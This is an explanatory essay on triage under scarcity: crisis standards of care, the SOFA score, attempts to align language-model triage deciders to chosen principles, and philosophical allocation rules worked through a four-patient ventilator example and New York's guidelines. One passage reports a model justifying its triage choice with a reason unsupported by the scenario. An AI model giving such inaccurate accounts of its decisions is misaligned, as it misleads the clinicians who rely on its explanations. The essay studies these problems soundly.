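# Aligning AI triage to a chosen principle for allocating scarce care

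## Triage under scarcity and what it means to align an AI to a principle

Triage is the ordering of patients for treatment when a hospital or medic cannot treat them all at once. In emergency departments, where it happens every day, triage mostly determines who waits. In a severe enough disaster, it determines who gets a ventilator. The people who write the rules must then choose an allocation principle, a moral rule for deciding who receives a scarce resource, such as saving the most lives, drawing lots or favouring the worst off. In recent years, researchers have given hypothetical versions of these choices to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have tried to make the models follow a principle that someone else has chosen.

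### Waiting and going without

The word "triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and first referred to sorting farm produce. *Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) sets three conditions for its strict medical sense: resources are at least modestly scarce, a health worker assesses each patient, and that worker follows an established plan instead of improvising. The plan matters most here because anyone who has it can check whether a nurse or a machine followed it.

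The military surgeons who wrote the early triage plans disagreed about whom to treat first. Napoleon's chief surgeon, Dominique-Jean Larrey, held that the most dangerously wounded came first, whatever their rank. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson argued for deferring treatment of the lightly hurt and those who would probably die anyway, so that surgeons could concentrate on men whom immediate treatment would probably save. Under a surgical manual from the First World War, even a man in urgent need might have to wait if his operation would take as long as treating a dozen others. Other planners of that war put the lightly wounded first because they could soon fight again. For the same reason, when the first penicillin reached North Africa in 1943, US military doctors gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea ahead of soldiers with infected wounds. All of these are forms of triage, but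 they sort patients for different purposes.

Ordinary hospital triage ranks patients by urgency. A clinician assigns each arriving patient a category that sets the order of assessment, as Mitchell, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) explain in *Triage systems in low-resource emergency care settings*. The sickest go first, but everyone eventually gets care. Under absolute scarcity, some patients will go without, and urgency alone may not determine who should be treated. If ten patients will die without a ventilator and the hospital has four, all ten rank as most urgent. The rule then needs another criterion, and the obvious candidates conflict because the patient in the greatest danger may also be the least likely to survive with a ventilator.

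### Crisis standards of care

In the United States, the official rules for this situation are called crisis standards of care. The Institute of Medicine (2009), then the health arm of the US National Academies, set out a framework for these standards during the H1N1 influenza pandemic. It defined them as a substantial change in usual healthcare operations, and in the level of care it is possible to deliver, that a pervasive or catastrophic disaster makes necessary. A state government formally declares the change when it expects prolonged crisis operations. The declaration gives doctors and nurses specific legal powers and protections when they allocate scarce resources. In most states, the health department is responsible for developing the protocols.

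The framework describes a continuum from conventional to crisis care. Conventional care uses the usual staff, space and supplies. Contingency care stretches them, for instance by substituting a less familiar drug for one in short supply, but remains functionally equivalent to usual care. Crisis care begins when there are too few resources to meet the usual standard. The committee concluded that clinicians may then give priority to the patients most likely to benefit. It added that a disaster changes the situation but not the ethical standards.

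Many states and hospital systems wrote or revised such protocols during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021) reported in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* that US hospitals had generally not activated them. The five-hospital Yale New Haven system, which they studied, approved a triage protocol but never activated it. There is therefore little record of how human triage teams behave under these rules, which would have been the natural benchmark for an AI.

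### The SOFA score

A protocol that favours patients likely to survive needs some measure of that likelihood. Most published US protocols use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, score. Clinicians rate six organ systems from 0 to 4, using the worst reading in a 24-hour period, and add the ratings for a total between 0 and 24. The table gives the two ends of each scale, following *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019).

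| Organ system | Measure | 0 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in the blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air breathed | above 400 | below 100, with breathing support |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, a test of responsiveness | 15 | below 6 |
| Circulation | Mean blood pressure, or the drugs needed to hold it up | above 70 mmHg | high doses of drugs such as norepinephrine |
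| Liver | Bilirubin in the blood | below 1.2 mg/dl | above 12 mg/dl |
| Clotting | Platelets, in thousands per microlitre | above 150 | below 20 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine in the blood, or urine output | below 1.2 mg/dl | above 5 mg/dl, or under 200 ml of urine a day |

A patient on a ventilator might have an oxygen ratio of 150 (3 points), slight confusion (1), a mean blood pressure of 65 without drugs (1), normal bilirubin (0), a platelet count of 90,000 (2) and a creatinine of 2.5 (2), for a total of 9.

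A higher score means worse expected survival and therefore lower priority under these protocols. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, sorted 111,885 intensive care stays into the tiers of several such systems. In a system developed in Pennsylvania, the top tier covers scores of 0 to 5 and the bottom tier covers scores of 12 or more. About 4 percent of top-tier stays ended in death in hospital, compared with about half of bottom-tier stays. The patient with a score of 9 would fall in the third of the four tiers. This system nearly reverses Larrey's order, because the patients with the most organ failure go last.

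Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that the SOFA score's designers meant it to describe organ dysfunction. Its accuracy in predicting outcomes for individual patients is disputed. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents an update that keeps the six organ systems but changes some measures and thresholds.

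### A language model as the decision-maker

In this field, an AI decision-maker is a program that takes a description of a situation and a list of options and returns one option, usually with a reason. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, assembled 62 triage scenarios of this kind, written by cognitive scientists. In one, an ambulance medic has just loaded a wounded man when the medic learns that the man is an armed robber. The clerk he shot is still inside the shop in equally serious condition, and the ambulance has room for only one patient. The model receives the story and two numbered options, keep the robber or swap him for the clerk, then writes its reasoning and gives the number of its choice.

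Medical knowledge does not settle that case, so the researchers can add an alignment target, which is the principle or set of attribute levels that the model should follow. An attribute is a named tendency of a decision-maker, such as fairness or risk aversion. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software in which the target is an optional input alongside the scenario and the choices. The scenario may include vital signs, injuries and available supplies. Without a target, the model is instructed only to reason step by step from medical knowledge. With the target "high moral desert", it is also instructed to favour patients who have shown moral merit, such as people injured while helping others.

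The target can change which patient the model treats first. In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without a target, the model treated the thief first and cited severity. Given the moral desert target, it treated the other person first and cited that person's "moral merit".

The model's stated reason for a triage choice deserves less trust than the choice itself. Hu and colleagues print an answer in which a model, told to be risk-averse, splits six casualties with an inexperienced colleague. It picks the option labelled risk-averse, which gives three of them a high chance of survival. The model explains that it can now concentrate on the most critical patients, although nothing in the scenario indicates that those three are the most critical. In their best-performing setup, the system also samples several answers,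 takes a weighted vote, and shows the user a reason drawn at random from the answers that agree with the winning choice.

These tasks are also much simpler than running a crowded intensive care unit. The options are fixed in advance, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not link their results to any clinical outcome.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Such a system can work in at least three senses: its medical judgments can be correct, it can follow the principle it was given, and that principle can be right.

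In the thief scenario, the model got the medicine right if it recognised that the thief's injuries were worse. It also followed its principle, because it was instructed to reward merit and did so. Whether merit should count at all is a separate question. The Institute of Medicine's framework lists "social worth" among the factors that should make no difference to how clinicians apply crisis standards. Engineers can therefore count the decision as a success even though it would be unacceptable in an American hospital.

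A model's choice alone may not show whether it made a medical error or failed to follow its principle. For example, a model told to save the most lives might give the last ventilator to the patient with the poorer chance of survival, either because it misjudged the chances or because it disregarded the instruction. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar ambiguity in emergency referrals by treating each decision as an estimate of how likely the patient is to need emergency care, combined with a value judgment about which mistake is worse. The researchers asked models for the probability and the decision in separate queries. For ventilators, a tester could state each patient's chance of survival in the case description.

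Doctors disagree about which principle for allocating scarce care is right, so no test of a model can show that it has the right one. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the 50, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same option. A state or a hospital still has to choose a principle, and then it needs to know whether the tool applies it. The main question in what follows is therefore whether a model follows the principle it was given, though a model that does so may still be following a bad principle.

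### What "reliably" would require

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide the reliability of AI agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, all separate from capability. They don't cover value alignment, so the scheme needs adapting for triage. A model that reliably follows a principle would make the right choice across cases, make the same choice when a case is repeated, ignore facts that the principle excludes, and behave the same when the wording or model version changes.

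Hu and colleagues measure alignment accuracy, the share of test cases in which the model picks the option labelled as matching the target. The labels are human judgments, assigned by each scenario's writer and reviewed by at least one other researcher. A model that always favours fairness will look perfectly aligned to a high-fairness target, so testers also have to ask for low fairness and check whether its answers change. In the *ALIGN* experiments, models with no target scored 50 percent on almost every attribute, which is the score a model gets by giving the same answers for high and low targets. Results can also depend on the choice of test cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that decisions about deploying an agent can vary with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty.

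To measure consistency across repeated runs, Rabanser and colleagues compute (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. Ten successes in ten runs score 1, nine score 0.64 and five score 0. Ten failures also score 1, so a model can be perfectly consistent and always wrong. Recent models already do well on consistency. When Chandak and colleagues put each dilemma to 12 models ten times, 11 of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, including cases that split the physicians. Nobody had given those models a principle, so they were repeating their own defaults. For a lottery, consistency means keeping the odds the same across runs, since a fair draw should not pick the same winner every time.

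It is harder to specify which facts should not affect triage. The Institute of Medicine's list of characteristics that should not affect how crisis standards apply includes race, age, disability, ability to pay, preexisting health conditions and past use of resources. A tester can change only one of these facts in a case and see whether the choice changes. But which facts should be excluded depends on the principle. A rule that favours the young has to use age, and two of the three protocols that Miller and colleagues examined lower the priority of patients with a heavy burden of chronic illness, which is hard to reconcile with the Institute's list. Whoever sets the principle has to specify which facts it excludes so that testers know which changes should make no difference.

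Rewording the instructions should not change an AI's triage decisions either. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by dividing a system's accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals. This ratio can miss changes that matter in triage. If a paraphrase makes one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, the ratio stays at 1 even though the treatment of two groups of patients has changed. Comparing the answers case by case would reveal the change.

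Switching to a new model version is a bigger change than rewording a phrase. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that all the models it tested ranked justice first among ethical values but resolved trade-offs among the other values differently. Steering does not remove such differences. With *ALIGN*'s moral instructions, two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, had almost the same average alignment accuracy (75.3 and 74.1 percent). But Llama scored higher on fairness (83.3 versus 66.7 percent), and Qwen scored higher on risk aversion (87.5 versus 62.5 percent). The dataset has only six scenarios on fairness and eight on risk aversion, so the exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable. Even so, a hospital that replaced one model with the other and checked only the average would have seen almost no change.

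## Choosing the allocation principle

Much of the modern debate about scarce care starts from *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009), which sorts eight principles into four families. Treating people equally can mean a lottery or first come, first served. Favouring the worst off can mean treating the sickest first or the youngest first. Maximising total benefit, the utilitarian family, can mean saving the most lives or the most years of life. The last family gives priority to socially useful people, for what they will do (vaccine makers in a pandemic) or for what they have already done (past organ donors).

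Persad and colleagues distinguish insufficient principles from flawed ones. An insufficient principle leaves out something morally relevant but can still be combined with others, while a flawed principle includes something that should not matter and so makes any combination containing it flawed. They judge that no single principle is sufficient and that two are flawed: "sickest first" and "first come, first served." Queues favor wealthy and well-connected people, who reach the front sooner. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes that other ethicists dispute these judgments.

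Their scheme gives social usefulness a small role because it cannot direct allocation on its own and is open to abuse. In the 1960s, Seattle committees rationing dialysis machines favoured parents and churchgoers, and critics complained that a nonconformist like Thoreau would have fared badly. The "moral desert" target in the *ALIGN* experiments is a principle of this kind.

### Four patients and one ventilator

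In *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, Cookson and Dolan compared principles by working out what each implies for a single rationing decision among four patients. The example below applies the same method to a ventilator. Four imaginary patients all need it now, for the same length of time, and only one can have it. Patient D has a disability that reduces D's remaining life expectancy from 55 years to 20.

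| Patient | Age | Survival with ventilator | Survival without | Years left if the patient survives | Gain in survival | Life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50% | 10% | 50 | 0.40 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 80% | 20% | 12 | 0.60 | 7.2 |
| C | 45 | 40% | 0% | 30 | 0.40 | 12 |
| D | 25 | 60% | 15% | 20 | 0.45 | 9 |

The last two columns come from two formulas:

- gain in survival (expected lives saved) = chance of survival with the ventilator − chance without it
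- expected life-years gained = gain in survival × years left if the patient survives

For B, the gain is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and 0.60 × 12 gives 7.2 life-years. Both figures are averages. If a hospital gave ventilators to 100 patients like B, about 60 would live who would otherwise have died.

### Saving the most lives

Under this principle, the ventilator goes to B, the patient whose chance of survival it raises most. Persad and colleagues think the principle hardly needs special justification, because every life is valuable and, other things being equal, saving five people is better than saving one. The hospital also doesn't have to compare one life with another. B's age, 70, and D's disability count only if they change the odds.

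Even this rule has more than one version. A hospital might rank patients by their chance of surviving with the ventilator instead of by how much the ventilator raises that chance. B ranks first either way in this example. But if B had a 50 percent chance of surviving without the ventilator, B's gain would fall to 0.30 and D would gain the most, although B would still be the most likely to survive with it. Time on the ventilator matters too. Suppose B would need it for two weeks and A for one. In those two weeks the hospital could treat A and then a second patient like A, saving an expected 0.80 lives instead of the 0.60 it would save by treating B.

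The philosopher John Taurek rejected the whole idea of counting. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined a rescuer who owns a supply of a life-saving drug. One patient, David, needs all of it to survive. Five others need a fifth each. Most people think the rescuer should save the five, because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek's reply is to ask for whom they are worse, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

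1. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anyone. His own death is worse for him than the deaths of five strangers.
2. Other people may take the same interest in David's welfare that he takes in it himself. A rescuer who owns the drug and happens to like David may therefore give it to him.
3. Merely liking someone is too feeble a reason to cancel a real duty. So the rescuer never had a duty to save the five.

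Taurek's reason is that when five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's, just as many mild headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. He refuses to value people the way we value objects in a fire, where it makes sense to save five instead of one. He suggests that a rescuer who cares equally about all six people should consider tossing a coin, which gives each of them a half chance of being saved. He would also toss a coin to choose between saving fifty people and saving one.

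The second step is the easiest to resist. Taurek accepts that a bystander may save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life, because the first stranger could permissibly choose to keep the arm. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, gives the natural answer that the arm's owner would lose an arm by saving the life, while the bystander would lose nothing. Taurek rejects this answer, but anyone who finds it convincing can agree that David may keep his own drug and still hold that an uninvolved rescuer should save the five. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues separately that ignoring the numbers leads to inconsistent choices.

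Taurek's conclusion also applies less directly to hospitals than to private rescuers. He sets aside special obligations, and he accepts that an army doctor with the last of the army's supply of a drug must give it to five soldiers, even if the doctor would rather save a foreign friend. Hospital ventilators are more like the army's drug than the private rescuer's. This rules out favouritism, but it doesn't establish that the hospital should count lives, because all four patients are its own.

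A better argument for counting in a hospital starts by imagining that the rule is chosen in advance. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four patients would survive with probability 0.26 if the hospital always treated B, and 0.23 if it drew lots. That person has a selfish reason to prefer always treating B. C, who already knows they will die without the ventilator, has no such reason. The argument's success therefore depends on whether C must accept a rule that would have been a good bet before anyone fell ill.

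Taurek's original case involves no uncertainty, but uncertainty is central to the ventilator case. Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* considers choices between individuals with different chances of being saved. Lawlor argues that people in the debate have wrongly been forced to pick a side, when both the numbers and giving people a chance can matter. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of one to give up for the other.

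### Saving the most years

Suppose a hospital can save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years, or three 70-year-olds who would live another 10 years each. Counting lives favours the older patients by three to one, but counting years favours the younger patient by 60 to 30. Persad and colleagues use this case to show that the two utilitarian rules conflict, and they say the right balance between them is unclear.

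The argument for counting years is that if living longer is good, saving more years is better than saving fewer. Counting years puts A first among the four patients, with 20 expected years, even though A's gain in survival is only two-thirds of B's.

One objection is that a total of life-years doesn't show who gets them. Adding one year to the lives of forty people gives the same total as adding forty years to one life, and an extra year counts the same for an 80-year-old as for a 20-year-old. Persad and colleagues accept this objection and conclude that life-years should be one of several considerations.

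D's case raises a harder problem. D gains 9 life-years and comes third, but without the disability would gain 0.45 × 55 = 24.75 and come first. The disability does not reduce D's chance of surviving the present illness in this example, yet D loses the ventilator because of it. A defender of the rule can accurately reply that it does not depend on disability as such, since a cancer that left D with 20 years would have the same effect. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that a shorter life expectancy is already a disadvantage and that the hospital should not add to it. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome, 1994) analyses this kind of case as a conflict between two aims, using the treatment of disabilities in Oregon's health rationing plan as the example.

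Oregon's 1992 proposal also used a measure of quality of life, according to *Disability and Health Care Rationing*. Quality weighting is a second way disability can lower a patient's score. A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a number that represents how good the person's health is. Persad and colleagues cite a British scale that rates moderately impaired mobility at 0.85 of perfect health. If D had that impairment, D's 9 years would count as 7.65. John, Millum and Wasserman report that many critics think ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness discriminates unfairly against disabled and chronically ill people. Persad and colleagues add that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else does. A hospital can address that objection by dropping the quality weights, but D would still lose to A because D's life expectancy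 is shorter. Whether American law allows a hospital to use life expectancy is a separate question.

A hospital could limit the effect by capping the number of future years that count for each survivor. The choice of cap determines who comes first, although each version below is a way to maximise life-years. With a cap of 5 years, the scores are 2.0 for A, 3.0 for B, 2.0 for C and 2.25 for D, so B comes first, as under the most-lives rule. With a cap of 20 years, the scores are 8, 7.2, 8 and 9, so D comes first. With no cap, A comes first.

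### Drawing lots

An equal lottery gives each of the four patients a 25 percent chance. Persad and colleagues note that a draw is quick, requires little knowledge about the patients, and is hard to corrupt. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) argues that a lottery is fair because, when people have equal claims to a thing that only one of them can have, an equal chance stands in for the equal claim. Saunders also argues that this can be a reason to hold a real draw when a "natural" lottery, such as order of arrival, may be biased.

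The lottery's expected number of lives saved is the average of the four gains, (0.40 + 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.45) ÷ 4, or about 0.46. Choosing B yields 0.60, so over 100 such decisions the lottery would save about 14 fewer lives. Persad and colleagues think the choice between a patient who could gain 40 years and one who could gain four months should not be random.

Defenders of a lottery can reply by limiting it to patients who are roughly equal, so that small differences don't decide who lives. *Lottery or Triage?* summarises a widely cited set of recommendations from 2020 that advised drawing lots among COVID-19 patients with similar prognoses. Participants in the deliberative study *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, however, disliked even the idea of a lottery when lives were at stake. Limiting the lottery also means somebody must decide what counts as "similar". If it means gains within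 0.10 of the best, B gets the ventilator outright. If the limit is 0.16, B and D draw lots, and if it is 0.21, all four patients do.

The philosopher John Broome has given the fullest account of why a lottery is fair. His *Selecting people randomly* (1984) argued that utilitarianism cannot adequately explain this fairness. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out a later version of Broome's theory, which is based on claims. On this version, a claim is a duty that others owe to the patient, as distinct from a general reason for wanting the patient to have the ventilator. Fairness requires others to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, and it concerns only how people fare relative to one another. So if the four patients have equal claims, a hospital would treat them perfectly fairly even if it left the ventilator in its box.

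Broome does not recommend leaving the ventilator unused, because he regards fairness as one good that other goods can outweigh. Using the ventilator does enough good to justify some unfairness, and a lottery limits that unfairness. Only one of the four patients gets the machine, but the procedure treats them all equally.

The same reasoning can lead to rejecting a lottery. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one. Taurek also considers the coin fair and would toss it, but Broome thinks the rescuer should save the five directly, because the greater good overrides fairness. For the ventilator, the question is whether an extra 0.14 expected lives justifies skipping the draw. Broome's theory gives no formula for this, and Piller says that each situation needs its own judgment.

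If claims differ in strength, proportionality suggests a weighted lottery. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (2016) states the rule, which amounts to:

- a patient's chance of winning = strength of that patient's claim ÷ sum of the strengths of all claims

The case for weighting is strongest when the differences are small. D's gain in survival is 0.45 and A's is 0.40. If the gains were equal, an even draw would look fair, so it would be odd for a difference of 0.05 to reduce A's chance from one-half to zero.

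The philosopher Brad Hooker objected with a case in which the claims are very unequal. One person needs a medicine to save their life, and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery gives the second person about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine, and Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk with the first person's life. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not require a lottery here, because a win for the much weaker claim would be so unfair that simply satisfying the stronger one is fairer than holding the draw. This reply saves the theory from an absurd result but leaves another boundary unspecified, the one between "slightly" and "very" unequal claims.

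Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that there is a different difficulty, which is that the weights are almost impossible to calculate. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* defends the weighted lottery against their argument. For the four patients, the odds are easy to calculate once someone has chosen a measure of claim strength. The table gives the odds under three measures that a hospital might defend.

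| Strength of claim measured by | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in survival | 22% | 32% | 22% | 24% |
| Life-years gained | 41% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| Risk of death without the ventilator | 25% | 23% | 28% | 24% |

B has the better chance in the first row and the worse chance in the other two. Piller explains why the theory does not determine which row is right. The young have stronger claims than the old if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but age makes no difference if they have a claim only to medical attention. Broome leaves the question of what patients have a claim to for further moral argument.

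### Favouring the worst off

Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Derek Parfit, who gave the view its standard form, distinguished it from a concern for equality. Egalitarians object to the gap between people, so they must see something good in closing it by harming the better off, even when nobody gains. Parfit thought this very hard to accept. A prioritarian cares only about how badly off each person is. Parfit compared this to people high on a mountain, who struggle to breathe and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian therefore sees no reason to leave a ventilator unused just to make patients equal.

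Prioritarians still care about the size of a benefit, so a large benefit to a better-off person can outweigh a small one to someone worse off. Parfit's view does not specify how much extra weight the worse-off person's benefit gets. In the example, A would gain 20 life-years and D would gain 9, so D comes ahead of A only if each of D's years counts more than 2.2 times as much as each of A's. That weight seems high if we compare the years they have already lived, 25 and 30, but less so if we compare their whole lives, because D would die at about 45 even after a successful rescue and A at about 80.

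Parfit also noticed that "worse off" can refer to a person's present condition or to their whole life. The main rules for favouring the worst off differ in which of these meanings they use.

**Sickest first** ranks patients by their present condition. C has no chance without the ventilator, so C comes first. The rule fits a strong moral impulse to rescue whoever is about to die. It is also practical, because healthier patients may recover unaided or a new supply may arrive in time for them. It therefore makes good sense in an ordinary emergency department.

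The standard objection is that this rule wastes resources. It ranks patients only by what would happen to them without treatment, so it takes no account of how much treatment helps. Giving the ventilator to C saves 0.40 expected lives, against 0.60 for B. If C's chance of survival with the ventilator were 5 percent instead of 40, C would still come first, for a gain of 0.05. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* observes that favouring the worst off and maximising benefit often conflict in transplantation too. A hospital can soften the objection by requiring a minimum benefit before urgency counts, but then prognosis partly determines who gets treated.

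Persad and colleagues go further and call the rule inherently flawed. In their example, a hospital gives a scarce liver to an acutely ill patient rather than a healthier one whose liver disease is progressing. When the second patient's liver fails, there may be no organ left, and that patient may end up worse off than the first ever was. Persad and colleagues consider how sick someone is today morally arbitrary. The rule also gives transplant centres an incentive to misrepresent their patients' health to get organs for them, and they report that some centres did so.

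The liver argument is weaker for ventilators because all four patients need the machine now, and none is healthy enough to wait for a later turn. The objection about waste still applies in full.

**Youngest first** compares patients by their whole lives, or at least by the years they have already lived. D comes first because someone who dies at 25 misses most of the life other people get. Persad and colleagues add that people who had to spread a limited supply of life-saving care across their own lives would prudently put more of it in the early years, to improve their chances of reaching old age. According to the related "fair innings" argument, everyone is entitled to an average life span. *Systemising triage* reports that a few COVID-19 guidelines adopted it and others explicitly rejected it.

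The obvious objection to favouring younger patients is that it is ageist. Persad and colleagues answer that today's 65-year-olds were once 25, so a rule that favours 25-year-olds can treat people equally over their lives. This argument works best for a permanent rule that people live under from birth. If the rule is first introduced during a pandemic, a 70-year-old patient did not have its protection at 25, although they have still lived to 70.

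They change the rule because of a second objection. Applied strictly, the rule would favour a two-month-old girl over a woman of 20, which they find wrong because the woman has plans and a developed personality, and other people have invested in her upbringing. Their preferred scheme, the complete lives system, gives the highest priority to people between roughly 15 and 40 and less to infants and the old. It also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses a lottery to choose among near-equals. A and D are both in the favoured age band, but the system aims at complete lives, and D will not have one even if the ventilator works. A would probably get the ventilator, and D would again lose because of the disability.

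**Priority to the socially disadvantaged** extends the whole-life view beyond years lived. If what matters is how badly off someone is over a lifetime, lifelong poverty counts as well as a short life. The table doesn't show who is poor, but suppose B has been poor since childhood and the other three have been comfortable. A hospital that gave enough weight to poverty would treat B, even though B is the oldest patient and ranks last on every other measure in this family.

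Persad and colleagues think that favouring the young has an appeal that favouring women, poor people or minorities lacks. Everyone is young at some time, but many people are never poor, so priority to the poor does not even out over a lifetime. They do hold that poor adolescents should rank equally with rich ones even though society has invested less in them. A supporter of priority for disadvantaged patients can reply that disadvantage does not even out by itself, which is a reason for a policy to offset it. That reply has some force, but the hospital would have to pry into patients' lives to apply the rule, a worry that Persad and colleagues raise about rewarding past service. The hospital would also need to decide whether D's disability counts as a social disadvantage. If it does, the disability that puts D behind A on life-years would move D up the list under this rule.

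### What the name of a principle leaves open

The table puts the results side by side, with the expected benefit of each rule.

| Rule | Who gets the ventilator | Expected lives saved | Expected life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | B | 0.60 | 7.2 |
| Most life-years | A | 0.40 | 20 |
| Sickest first | C | 0.40 | 12 |
| Youngest first | D | 0.45 | 9 |
| Equal lottery | anyone, 25% each | 0.46 | 12.1 |
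| Lottery weighted by gain in survival | B likeliest | 0.48 | 11.4 |
| Lottery weighted by life-years gained | A likeliest | 0.44 | 14.0 |

Each of the four patients comes first under some rule. A utilitarian rule can put A or B first, or D with a 20-year cap. Prioritizing the worst off can put C or D first, or B if poverty counts. These disagreements arise even though the medical facts and probabilities are all known exactly.

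An instruction to "be utilitarian" is therefore too ambiguous to serve as an alignment target. One model could choose A and another B, and both could be following the instruction. Their alignment accuracy would then depend on which kind of utilitarian wrote the labels. A tester who had life-years in mind would mark the model that chose B wrong, and might easily blame the model for a low score caused by the ambiguous instruction.

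Mixtures of principles are more plausible morally but harder to specify. Persad and colleagues describe the complete lives system as a framework, not an algorithm. They prefer balancing its principles to ranking them strictly, and they give no weights. A committee of doctors can work with such a framework by arguing about each case. A model given only the framework has to supply the weights itself, and testers have no agreed answer to check them against. A strict order is easier to check but can be crude. With the same two principles, the ventilator goes to B under "most lives, then youngest" and to D under "youngest, then most lives".

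A checkable target for this ventilator might be to choose the patient whose chance of leaving hospital alive rises most with treatment, treat gains within five percentage points of the highest as ties, break ties by a draw with equal odds, and ignore age, disability and expected years of life after discharge. If the survival figures in the example refer to leaving hospital alive, the answer is B, 15 points ahead of D. Someone who thinks A should get the ventilator can see which clause to dispute.

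## Turning the principle into a bedside score or a draw

The four-patient example gave each patient's chance of survival, but hospital staff have to estimate those chances quickly. *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (White and Lo, 2020) sets out a model policy that many US hospitals were adopting early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It gives a triage team about 90 minutes from when staff recognise that a patient probably needs critical care. Protocols of this kind therefore rely on facts that a team can look up, such as a diagnosis, an organ-failure score, an age or an address. These facts are proxies, and they sometimes favour a different patient from the one the principle favours.

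### New York's exclusions, colours and lottery

The main goal of the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) is to save the most lives in an influenza pandemic. A life counts as saved if the patient survives the present illness, however long they live afterwards. The attending physician collects the clinical data, and a triage officer or committee that has no contact with the patient then decides.

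The first step denies ventilators during a shortage to patients with conditions that kill almost immediately even with aggressive treatment, such as a cardiac arrest that does not respond to standard measures, or burns that leave at most a 10 percent chance of survival. This serves the most-lives principle, since a ventilator would save very few of these patients. The Task Force removed kidney dialysis from an earlier draft of the exclusion list because needing dialysis does not mean that death is near. It also removed advanced cancer "with poor prognosis", because doctors would interpret the phrase differently. And it declined to exclude people with do-not-resuscitate orders, because such an order records a wish about one treatment and is a poor guide to the chance of survival.

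The second step sorts the remaining patients into colour-coded groups by SOFA score. The third repeats the scoring after 48 and 120 hours on the ventilator.

| Colour | Access to a ventilator | First assessment | At 48 hours | At 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Highest | SOFA below 7, or only one failing organ | Below 7 and falling; or below 11 and falling, for patients who began in yellow | Below 7 and falling progressively |
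| Yellow | After all red patients | 8 to 11 | Below 7 and unchanged | Below 7, with a fall of less than 3 points in 72 hours |
| Blue | None during a shortage | Above 11, or an exclusion | Above 11, or 8 to 11 and unchanged, or an exclusion | Above 11, or below 7 and unchanged, or an exclusion |

A fourth colour, green, is for patients who do not need a ventilator. The charts have gaps. A score of 7 has no colour at the first assessment, although a footnote treats it as red. At 120 hours, no row covers scores from 8 to 11, so a patient who has improved from 11 to 9 has no colour. A committee can fill these gaps using the guideline's general rule that improving patients keep the ventilator. A program would also have to fill them, and its users might never notice.

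The Task Force intended red for patients who will probably recover with a ventilator and probably not without one. This is close to the gain in survival from the four-patient example, but that gain can't be calculated from a SOFA score, which doesn't give a patient's chances of survival with and without a ventilator.

If there are more red adults than ventilators, the hospital draws lots, and it holds a new draw each time a ventilator becomes free. Any child of 17 or under in the pool comes before the adults. The Task Force rejected a lottery as the main method because it would save fewer lives, but accepted one among patients of the same colour. It forbade the committee to compare those patients with each other, because a score of 5 does not show a lower risk than a score of 6, and because it feared that such ranking would make doctors abandon their duty to each individual. It preferred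 a draw to first come, first served because poorer people may lack transport or hear about the pandemic later.

The draw is meant to treat patients equally when medical evidence can't distinguish between them, but the evidence may still distinguish between some patients in New York's red band. In the intensive care stays that Miller and colleagues analysed, about 4 percent of patients scoring 0 to 5 died in hospital, compared with about 12 percent of those scoring 6 to 8. The red band includes scores from both groups, so some draws would treat patients with rather different risks as equal. The 2020 recommendations to draw lots among patients with similar prognoses have the same problem.

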